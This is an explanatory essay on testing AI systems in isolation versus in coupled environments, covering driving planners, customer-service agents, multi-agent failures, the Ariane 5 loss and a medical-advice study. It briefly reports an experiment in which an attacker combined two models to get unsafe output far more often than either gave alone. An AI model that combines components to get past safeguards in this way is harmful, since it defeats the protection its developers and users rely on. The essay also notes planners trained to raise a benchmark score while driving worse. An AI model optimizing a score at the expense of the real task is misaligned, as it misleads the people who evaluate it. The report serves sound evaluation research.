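# Testing AI systems in realistic, connected environments and testing them in isolation

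## What isolated and coupled tests are

Developers, buyers and regulators test AI systems to find out how the systems will behave in use. Broadly, they can give a system inputs chosen in advance and score its outputs, or they can place it among the software, people, other AI systems and opponents it will meet in use, or stand-ins for these, and watch what happens as these respond. The same system can produce quite different results in the two kinds of test.

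For example, *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving planners, AI models that turn a car's sensor data into a path to follow, in street scenes rebuilt from real recordings. In one set of runs, the other vehicles repeated exactly what they had done in the recording. In the other set, they started from the same positions and kept to the same routes, but braked when something was in their way. Over 656 paired runs, the number ending in a collision that was not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reacting traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes in which the tested car had slowed or left its recorded path and a replayed car drove into the back of it. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, a change within statistical noise. A tester using only replayed traffic would have seen mostly crashes caused by the replay.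 The four planners ranked in the same order in both sets, though neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate statistically. Li and colleagues did not check whether their reacting traffic behaves like real traffic, so the figure of 9 is little guide to how often such collisions would happen on a real road.

### Model, agent and deployed system

"The AI" can mean at least three things to a tester. The *model* is the trained AI, which turns an input into an output. An *agent* is a model with the tools, memory and control loop that let it act over many steps. The *deployed system* is the agents, other software, people and organisation that work together in actual use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions for military staff work, but they also apply in a call centre.

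A tester judges single outputs when testing a model, but a whole chain of actions when testing an agent. Each of the agent's outputs becomes part of its next input, so a small variation early on can change the course of the rest of the run. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories is a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has touched the software. Testing a deployed system also includes testing who decides what and who knows what, both of which can change when an organisation brings in an agent.

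*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, illustrates the levels with a general-purpose model that makes things up. On its own, the model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and if the chatbot can also take actions, it may pay out the wrong refund.

### Does anything react?

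An *isolated evaluation* tests one component on inputs the tester chooses, with nothing else reacting to its outputs. In a *coupled test environment*, the component's outputs change what other parts or people do, and the component receives their reactions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes many traditional benchmarks much like isolated evaluations, with a fixed input, a single score for the output, and an environment that does not change in response to the model.

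*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coupled driving test with two equations. At step *t* the planner π receives an observation *z*ₜ and requests a movement *u*ₜ = π(*z*ₜ). Everything outside the planner, written Φ, then produces the next observation, *z*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*z*ₜ, *u*ₜ). In a fully isolated test, *u*ₜ drops out of the second equation because the tester has already prepared the next input. In a coupled test, an error can lead to further errors, and the planner's actions partly determine the situations it is tested in. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an isolated test scores a planner in situations an expert driver got into, while a coupled test scores it in situations it got itself into. Driving researchers call isolated testing open-loop and coupled testing closed-loop.

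A fixed set of questions is an isolated test, however hard the questions are. A test in which an agent writes code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can do no damage, is coupled, because the interpreter that runs the code responds to what the agent does. The agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. But an interpreter has no goals and never misunderstands an instruction the way a customer might, so it helps to say what a test is coupled to.

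*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on telephone support using a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The agent can change settings on the customer's account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the mock phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. In a second version, there is no customer, and the agent gets a written ticket and works all the tools itself. Success rates were 18% lower with the customer than without for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini, both models from 2025. Even the second version is not strictly isolated, because it removes only the coupling to the customer, and the phone and the database still respond to commands.

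Replayed traffic is also partly coupled. The tested car's camera views change as it moves, but the other drivers don't react to it. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that uses this setup, describes it as a hybrid. A field trial is normally fully coupled, because real people act on the system's output. But if a hospital runs a diagnostic model in the background and no doctor sees the results, the evaluation is isolated even though the patients are real.

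### Realism is a separate matter

That last case shows that coupling and realism do not always occur together. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving tests for highway roadworks, includes both realistic tests that are uncoupled and artificial tests that are coupled. The realistic tests replay sensor data recorded on real highways, which cannot respond to what the car does. The artificial ones use roadworks built in the driving simulator CARLA, which do respond. In the simulator, one of two planners got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replay cannot show this trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

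Artificial partners also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report that annotators who read conversations from the customer-service tests found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of the telephone-support conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 47% of the airline ones. Between 6% and 13% of conversations contained a mistake bad enough to make the task impossible, so an agent that failed there failed because of the simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing the simulated user with human users while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. Designers of a coupled test still have to decide how closely each part must copy the real thing (*fidelity*) and how well the mix of conditions must match the mix in use (*representativeness*).

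### What isolated tests are good for

Isolated tests get a rough press in much of this literature, and the case for them is better than that suggests.

Isolated tests are usually quick and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coupled run in CARLA takes hours per model and gives different results from one run to the next, whereas scoring a single predicted path is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly reproducible. Isolated tests are usually cheap too, but not always. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). But the same paper reports that running HELM, a large suite of mostly fixed tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000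 hours on A100 processors for the open ones. Barres and colleagues spent about $40 on one pass through every task in τ²-Bench, which is coupled. Both size and realism raise the cost of a test. Road tests, as Li and colleagues note, are expensive, potentially unsafe and hard to scale.

Isolated tests have their clearest advantage in comparisons across laboratories. Two teams that use the same fixed inputs can be sure they gave their systems the same test, but if the test includes a simulated user, they have to agree on that user too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model, reports that one agent's score on retail tasks went from 57.0 to 80.7 when only the model playing the customer changed, a larger gap than many published improvements. Rankings were steadier than scores, and in telephone support the full order of four models stayed the same. Singapore AISI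 lists the comparability of system-level results among the unsolved problems.

Isolation also helps to locate a fault. If a support agent fails with a customer but succeeds without one, the problem is in the conversation. If it fails both ways, changing how it talks will not be enough. When a system leaks private data, testing each component can show whether the leak occurs in tool use or in the final output, and so which safeguard needs repair. Isolation can also help to identify the cause of an improvement. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that testing a complete agent helps decide which agent to deploy, but that a claim about the model inside requires a comparison that keeps the surrounding software fixed. Otherwise, the improvement may be due to the tools rather than the model.

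Isolated tests can also rule a component out early. If a model cannot do its job on clean inputs without interference, there is little point in putting it through a large exercise. Where failure is dangerous, the order of tests is also an ethical matter. Weidinger and colleagues point out that drug developers go through staged pre-clinical tests before they expose patients. A pass establishes much less than a failure, however. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a model with top benchmark scores may "fail completely as an agent" because it invents tool calls or cannot recover from an ambiguous request. A failure counts only if the test did not cause it, and the 195 rear-end collisions in replayed traffic show that a test can cause failures.

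### From component to mission

Engineers who buy and build complex equipment have long combined the two kinds of evidence in stages. *Developmental testing* looks for faults and checks a system against its specification while it is being developed. *Operational testing* has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to see whether it accomplishes its mission. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. It enters service only after passing both.

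This division only roughly matches the one between isolated and coupled tests. Developmental testing starts with single components but also covers how hardware and software work together, so much of it is coupled. The focus shifts from whether the system meets its specification to whether its users can do the job with it.

The scheme saves effort because each stage relies on the assurance gained at the stage below and tests only what the new stage adds. Richard and colleagues name two conditions for this to work. A component's behaviour in its own test must reliably predict its behaviour once embedded, and testers must be able to reason about the whole from the parts and their specified connections. Agents make both conditions harder to meet because they send each other text composed on the spot, which no design document specifies in advance. This can lead to *interaction failures*, in which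 the whole fails even though each part behaves as its own tests indicated.

Testing in two phases, each done only once, is also poorly suited to AI. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. Developers then have to retrain and retest the models, and this cycle continues for as long as the system is in use.

### Claim, evidence and argument

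An *assurance case* sets out in full why test results, from whatever mix of tests, justify putting a system to work. It consists of a claim about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices, mainly from US, British and NATO sources, and concluded that for agents the argument is the weakest part. An organisation can have a sensible claim and plenty of sound results but no argument connecting them. The review's conclusion rests mostly on reasoning from the properties of agents, without new experiments. Its sources were public documents and a dozen expert interviews, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps.

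Driving researchers have directly tested whether a higher score on the NAVSIM benchmark shows that a planner drives better. NAVSIM simulates four seconds of a planned path among replayed traffic. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were alike in the other things the benchmark measures, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic, by 8.8 metres on average. The scores, which range from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.00002 because the original formula gave direction no weight. (A later version includes it.) Developers who train a planner to raise the score can therefore make it worse at keeping to the correct direction without noticing. After such training, two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive scored higher but kept to the correct direction less often, although another planner, NoRD, improved on both.

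Wang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same benchmark by comparing published isolated scores with results from coupled tests in CARLA. The older measure, the distance between the planned path and a reference path, had no significant relation to coupled results across seven planners (a rank correlation of −0.36). The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight. Some planners still changed places in the ranking. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the coupled test, where driving too slowly lowers the score. Eight planners is a small sample, and the coupled results themselves come from a simulator. The two studies are compatible, because a score can rank existing planners well and stop doing so once developers train against it.

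The dispute over isolated tests is partly about the quality of the evidence and partly about whether it suits the decisions based on it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) mentions faulty evidence, such as test questions that leak into training data. Its main criticism is that benchmarks measure things like how often a system gives the most accurate answer, when the people making decisions about the system want to know whether it improves anybody's work. Weidinger and colleagues object that companies and public bodies use static benchmark results to justify releases, purchases and policy, when the results fall far short of supporting such decisions. They report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

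Their remedy is an "evaluation science" like those that developed around cars, aircraft and medicines. It would need measures that track performance in real use and are repeatedly refined, and institutions with the money and authority to run the tests. It would still include isolated tests, but field results would be used to correct them. For example, a benchmark might show that a model's code runs, while monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The benchmark's makers could then add a test of whether people can understand the model's code.

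## Why parts that pass their own tests can fail together

Suppose a company uses one AI agent to book flights and another to book hotels, and an employee has a meeting in Singapore on the 5th. The flight agent finds a good overnight flight that leaves on the 3rd and lands on the 4th, and it gives the hotel agent the 3rd as the travel date. The hotel agent books a room from that date, as it did correctly for hundreds of same-day trips in testing. When the employee arrives, the hotel has given the room away because nobody checked in on the first night. The flight was sensible and the room matched the date given, so neither agent's own tests would have caught this interaction failure.

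Other failures can look the same to the stranded employee but need different repairs. If the hotel agent receives the right city and books a room in the wrong one, it has a component fault, which tests of that agent can find. If the hotel chain redesigns its website and the agent misreads the new pages, its input data have changed, and it would fail with or without a flight agent. If the testers had a written requirement to handle overnight flights and never tried one, they tested too little. In the example, though, the testers could have tested every requirement for both agents without finding the problem, because neither set of requirements specified what "travel date" meant to the other agent.

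After an interaction failure, someone can nearly always write a test of a single part that would have caught it, which makes the failure look like undertesting. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what testers could have learned beforehand from the part and its specification. If the part would have passed every further test drawn from that specification, more testing of the same kind would not have caught the failure.

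### The inference from parts to whole

The two conditions behind staged testing are that parts behave inside the system as they did in their own tests and that designers specify the connections in advance. These can be read as premises for the conclusion that testers can work out how the whole will behave from its parts and their connections.

The first premise only has to be approximately true. Richard and colleagues point out that integration testing exists because engineers expect parts to behave somewhat differently once connected. The inference still holds as long as these differences stay within known limits and engineers can trace each one to a decision about how to connect the parts.

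Whether a part stays within those limits depends on its inputs. The tester supplies them in a component test, but the neighbouring parts supply them in the assembled system. This does no harm if the designers know the range of what the neighbours can deliver and the testers cover it. When agents write to each other, the designers usually don't know that range. Agents that share a memory can also all change at once, and watching any single agent would not reveal that the whole group had shifted.

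For most conventional equipment, testers can write test cases from an interface specification and check both sides of a connection against it. Messages between AI agents often have no such specification.

Even when both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if someone has divided the requirements for the whole system into requirements for the parts without leaving any out. A property that belongs only to the combination can be missing from every part's specification, even when each specification is complete for its own part. For example, "book a flight" and "book a hotel" can each be fully specified without any requirement that the dates match.

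### Ten parts at 99%

The simplest way to estimate a system's reliability from its parts is to multiply their reliabilities. If a job needs ten parts to work, each part works 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so it fails about one time in ten.

Multiplying the test scores of two parts, A and B, assumes that A's real outputs are no harder for B than the tester's inputs. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability that B works given that A has worked. A component test of B instead measures how often B works on the tester's inputs.

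Suppose each of the ten parts still works on 99% of jobs in the assembled system, but their failures are not independent. If every part must work for the system to succeed, the system succeeds on 99% of jobs when all ten parts fail on exactly the same jobs, and on 90% when no two parts ever fail on the same job. Independent failures would give about 90.4%, so dependence can lower the success rate only slightly.

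Backups and checkers help less when they fail on the same jobs as the parts they support. For example, two units might each fail on 1% of jobs, with either one able to complete a job alone. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of jobs, or one in 10,000. If they always fail on the same jobs, both fail on one in 100, and the backup is useless. Even if only a tenth of each unit's failures are shared and the rest are independent, both fail on about 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011 of jobs, about 11 times the rate for fully independent failures.

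Agents share failures when they run on the same model, read the same memory or rely on the same data source. If a writing agent picks up an error from a faulty database, a reviewing agent that consults the same database will confirm it. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, which testing any one system cannot reveal. They suggest buying from different suppliers, although those suppliers may have trained their models on much the same data.

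There is a larger gap in the multiplication. Call *C* the event that every part does its own job correctly. The probability that the whole succeeds is then

P(success) = P(success | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(success | not *C*) × P(not *C*).

The product of reliabilities estimates only P(*C*). Treating it as the system's reliability assumes that P(success | *C*) is 1 and P(success | not *C*) is 0. Suppose one trip in twenty involves an overnight flight and goes wrong as in the example. Then P(success | *C*) is 0.95, and a ten-part booking system that never recovers from an error succeeds about 86% of the time, instead of the 90% given by the product. No test of a single part can measure that 0.95. A system can also succeed more often than the product predicts if later parts repair enough earlier mistakes.

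### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, took off on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds later it lost all guidance information, and it broke up within a few seconds. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure started in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

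Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that crews could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to that speed into a 16-bit format, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number grew larger than that, and the conversion failed.

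The unit's processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software on the same flight and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The engineers had duplicated the unit to protect against random hardware failures, which are unlikely to hit both copies at once, but the duplication gave no protection against a design error that both copies shared.

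The engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this type and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, and because they had reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The variable that caused the failure did stay within its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory.

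The Ariane 5 test programme moved up from components to the whole system, with each level checking what the level below could not. At the equipment level, testers put the inertial unit through conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was likely to impose, but they never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. At the system level, engineers ran many simulated flights in which real equipment reacted to the simulated rocket, but they replaced the two inertial units with software models.

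The project originally planned to include the real units but reversed this in 1992, partly because their own tests had supposedly fully qualified them. Among other reasons, the test signals could not match the precision of real measurements, and the unit ran on a 1-millisecond cycle while the simulation ran on a 6-millisecond one. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It would have sacrificed some accuracy in the simulation to find out whether the real unit worked in the new rocket.

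It is debatable whether this was an interaction failure. The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system", which sounds like a component fault, but the supplier had followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down. There is also a good case for calling it undertesting, because the Board found that a ground test of the unit alone, with a turntable and simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight, would have exposed the failure. An isolated test would have been enough if someone had realised which inputs to use.

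But testers would have had to consider the rest of the rocket to see a reason to use those inputs. A simulated flight with the real unit in place would have supplied the Ariane 5 trajectory automatically, even if no one suspected that it mattered. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board recommended complete tests of this kind before every mission, with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

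### Four pathways in assemblies of agents

Ariane's engineers could have written the trajectory into the specification, but designers of a group of agents may have nothing comparable to specify. Richard and colleagues describe four ways such a group can behave differently from what tests of the individual agents suggest.

In *emergence*, the assembly produces behaviour that nobody can trace to a particular component. Clear examples are hard to find, almost by definition. The nearest experimental result in their review comes from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who combined two models that each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone. The combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time. An attacker combined the models in that experiment, so it is weak evidence about what agents do by accident when they work together normally. But it does show that judging a system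 by the separate safety records of its parts can badly underestimate the risk.

*Joint inconsistency*, the pathway in the travel example, occurs when outputs that are valid separately contradict each other once combined. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning system in which separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three are based on different positions and timetables for the same forces. Human staff officers might have noticed the conflict while coordinating with each other, but in this scenario an agent has taken over that work. Testing any one planner cannot reveal the defect because it exists only when the plans are combined.

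In *propagation*, an error passes from agent to agent and seems more credible each time one relays it, sometimes reaching a human user who cannot see how weak the original evidence was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. The pipeline still produced a confident probability. In another case, the agents criticised each other's answers, which is a common remedy for propagation, but this made the result worse because the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view.

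How much errors grow depends heavily on how agents pass work to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system only pooled their outputs, and 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

The last, broader pathway is *configuration*: the way designers connect agents can affect the outcome as much as the agents themselves. Richard and colleagues cite two studies in which the choice of framework, the software that organises the agents, mattered about as much as the choice of model. A model's high score therefore covers only part of the system an organisation is about to deploy. Testing every arrangement soon becomes impractical as agents are added.

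### What failed runs contain

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) contains the largest catalogue of such failures. Its 14 failure modes come from an analysis of 150 traces, the step-by-step records of runs, by expert human annotators. The annotators agreed closely on how to apply the list, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model helped label the full dataset, which contains more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks.

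The 14 modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, cite misalignment between agents as 36.94% of failures, which leaves most failures in the other two groups. Not all of those are interaction failures, because a badly designed system can also fail when one agent does its own job poorly.

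A share of failures also doesn't give a failure rate. Measuring how often assembly causes failures would require testing the same agents separately on the jobs they received in the assembly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar limit, since its taxonomy covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. A garbled message that another agent corrected would not appear in it. The study allows several labels per run because failures often have several interacting causes. This seems right, and it makes dividing failures neatly into percentages seem a little artificial.

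### One agent or several

Researchers can test the effect of combining agents more directly with a controlled comparison, in which they give the same job to one agent and to a team built from the same model. If the team does not also receive more computing power, differences in the result come from how the agents are organised.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent systems in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The largest relative improvement over a single agent was 80.8%, when agents worked under a central coordinator on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate pieces. Every multi-agent arrangement they tried did worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step constrains the next. The largest relative decline was 70.0%, when the agents worked separately on that game.

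Their results were also partly predictable. A statistical model based on features of the task and the coordination picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It was much weaker at predicting the scores themselves, explaining about 37% of the variation in performance. Adding agents helped when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and hurt above that, a pattern that looked simple enough to use as a rule.

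Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* using τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark with a simulated user. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model, in which one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another handled the database, and the third advised on company policy. They registered the plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. In the 13 combinations of model and service area that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. In the two clear cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

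Some of the losses were very large. On telephone support, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 91.3% of conversations alone but only 10.7% as a team. Someone who tested only the single agent would have had good evidence about the model but would have greatly overestimated the team.

Some of the reasons are simple. The team's text output was capped at four times a fairly high amount for the single agent, and the team hit that cap in 68% of conversations in the telephone-support test. When the cap was removed in the three cases at or below the 45% line, the team at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times the typical amount of text.

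The handover between the planner and the database agent was also poor. Only 680 of the planner's 2,744 orders to change the database, about 25%, were carried out exactly as issued. The planner had never seen the list of database tools, so 13% of its orders named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong names for the details. The database agent corrected these, but it refused or diverted another 41%. Both agents ran on the same model, which could evidently use the tools well when it could see them. Yang and Shi had aimed for 90% of orders to be executed exactly, and they acknowledge that the system missed this target. Their experiment shows convincingly that competent agents can work badly together, but it is much weaker evidence about teams of agents in general.

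In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) also found results that favour a single agent. They tested questions that require several facts in sequence, and gave the single agent and the teams equal limits on the text models generate while thinking. The single agent matched or beat the teams at nearly every limit.

The best counter-evidence is *AgentRadio* (2026), which describes a way to keep four agents passively aware of each other's work during long tasks. Because the full system cost about six times as much as a single agent, the paper also tested a single agent with six independent attempts, keeping the best. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent reached 37.9% this way, while the full system reached 62.1% at nearly the same cost. With a DeepSeek model, the gap was 19.4 points. Extra spending alone explains little of the full system's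 advantage, since six attempts beat one by only 5.6 points with Opus and 2.4 with DeepSeek.

So going from one agent to several can ruin performance or greatly improve it. The improvements are almost as much of a problem for testers as the losses, because neither was visible in the single agent's score.

### Differences smaller than the noise

Testing the whole assembly, the obvious response, gives results that vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy discovered this while testing a shared record of failed attempts, which they had built so that agents could learn what not to repeat. They wanted to compare two ways of reading the record with having no record at all. The record was empty on the first attempt at each task, so any difference between the methods on that attempt had to come mostly from chance.

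In the first run of an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the largest difference was 18 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. In a repeat run, the difference was 3 points in the opposite direction. The cleanest comparison was between having no record and using a reading method that did nothing while the record was empty. The two runs gave gaps of 10 and 0 points for this comparison, an average of 5, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

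Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published results for coordination designs and found that seven were improvements of less than 12 points. Richard and colleagues read too much into this when they cite it as evidence that the effects of assembly are often smaller than an assembly's own variability. The noise estimate comes from one model on one set of tasks, while the published improvements come from other models, tasks and even units of measurement. The ten results also come from eight papers, two of which appear twice. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison "not a verdict" on the systems involved, and in their own smaller trial on airline tasks the gaps on the first attempt were close to zero.

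The practical warning holds even without the seven-in-ten figure. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a real 5-point improvement on the retail tasks would take about 1,000 tasks, even if both designs attempted the same ones, and the public set contains 114. They recommend first measuring the noise for the same model and tasks, then scoring coordination only on attempts where it could have affected the result. The 24-point gain in *AgentRadio* and the 28-point average loss in Yang and Shi's experiment are both larger than the noise they found, though neither was measured in the setting they studied.

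Repeating runs helps, but ten repetitions may be too few. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, ran every combination of conditions ten times. Results for 93 of the 172 combinations were still imprecise enough to justify up to ten more runs under a rule fixed in advance. The study omitted the extra runs because its main conclusions pooled many combinations. That is reasonable for a general finding about coordination, but pooled results are not enough for an organisation about to deploy one particular combination.

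### Can strict interfaces restore the inference?

An engineer might reply that these failures are a reason to build better interfaces. Aircraft and power stations contain thousands of parts from different suppliers, and component tests are still useful for them. Each part comes with a contract that its outputs will stay within stated limits if its inputs do. When the guaranteed outputs of one part always meet the conditions of the next, engineers can combine separate safety arguments for the parts into one for the whole.

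Ariane 501 supports the argument that more complete specifications can prevent such failures. The inertial unit had a limit on horizontal speed that its specification did not mention. The Inquiry Board thought that the specification of every mission-critical device should have to state such limits, and that stating this one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Comparing the stated limit with the flight plan would have been enough, without any new theory of complex systems.

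Contracts can also allow for parts that sometimes fail. Richard and colleagues describe a probabilistic version that requires an agent to meet its conditions with at least a stated probability. If ten agents each meet their contracts on at least 99% of the system's jobs, then all ten do so together on at least 90% of jobs, because their failure rates add up to at most 10%, whether or not the failures are independent. But the 99% has to hold for the inputs the agents actually send each other, which brings back the original difficulty unless the contract defines acceptable inputs precisely enough to check.

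This is feasible for the form of a message. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team of agents that had done unusually badly, built on a small, older model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of the three test sets, more than half of the team's failures were formatting errors, where the system produced no final answer because an agent had not followed the required layout, which software can enforce. Yang and Shi likewise tried showing their planner the list of database tools. In a small trial, the share of orders executed exactly rose from about 25% to 72% (13 of 18). Two of the five remaining misses were refusals on policy grounds, which a better view of the tools would not have changed. They did not repeat the full experiment with the repair, so it is unknown how much of the 28-point loss it would have recovered.

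The content of a message is harder to check. A check can confirm that the travel date is a date, that it lies in the future and that it comes from an authorised agent. The 3rd passes all three checks, whether it means departure or arrival. Richard and colleagues point out that validators placed between agents catch malformed or out-of-range content but miss content that is well formed and wrong. In the travel case, the designers now know about the problem and could replace "travel date" with separate fields for departure and arrival. But an agent that writes free text can create a new ambiguity in every message, and nobody can add fields for all of them in advance.

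A tighter format also leaves out information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on when teams beat a single agent on the same budget, notes that agents have to compress their reasoning into messages of limited length. Each layer of agents loses some information, and the losses compound. For example, a form with two date fields has no room for a note that the employee is also bringing a colleague, and designers who add room for such notes are using free text again.

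Tests of individual parts predict the behavior of the whole system most reliably where a check applies to actions instead of messages. A rule such as "no refund above $500 without approval" can be enforced at the point where an agent's output becomes a command to the payment system. The check blocks an unapproved payment however muddled the preceding conversation was, so testers can establish that the rule holds by testing the check and making sure that agents cannot bypass it. They still will not know whether refunds below $500 go to the right people. Testing parts separately is therefore much better suited to showing that a system obeys firm prohibitions than to showing that it will do its job well.

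Contracts between parts work better when the division of labour reflects a real difference between them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, considers multi-agent designs most defensible when the agents have different permissions, models, sensors or owners, or expertise that others can verify independently. These differences give testers something definite to check. A team of identical models assigned different roles has fewer natural boundaries for contracts, and its members are likely to share blind spots.

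Finally, someone must be able to impose the interface. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that all belong to one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. An insurer can redesign every message in its own claims pipeline. It can negotiate a format with the repair shops it works with regularly, but it cannot inspect or retest their agents whenever they change. If a customer sends their own agent to argue about a claim, the insurer has to deal with whatever that agent writes.

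## People as part of what is tested

How well an AI system performs depends partly on what people tell it, which outputs they accept or ignore, and how much time they have to step in when something goes wrong. Nobody can make a worried customer, for example, follow an agreed message format. A test without people can therefore measure the AI accurately but may poorly predict how well people will do with it.

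### Medical advice for the public

A randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 shows how large the difference can be. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had a medical problem, decide what to do about it and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might be responsible.

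The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models in use in 2024 or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions to the models without a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
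|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the course of action. Overall, 43.0% of responses chose the right one, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

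Performance on naming conditions fell from about 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in conversation, and then by roughly half between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The transcripts help explain the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

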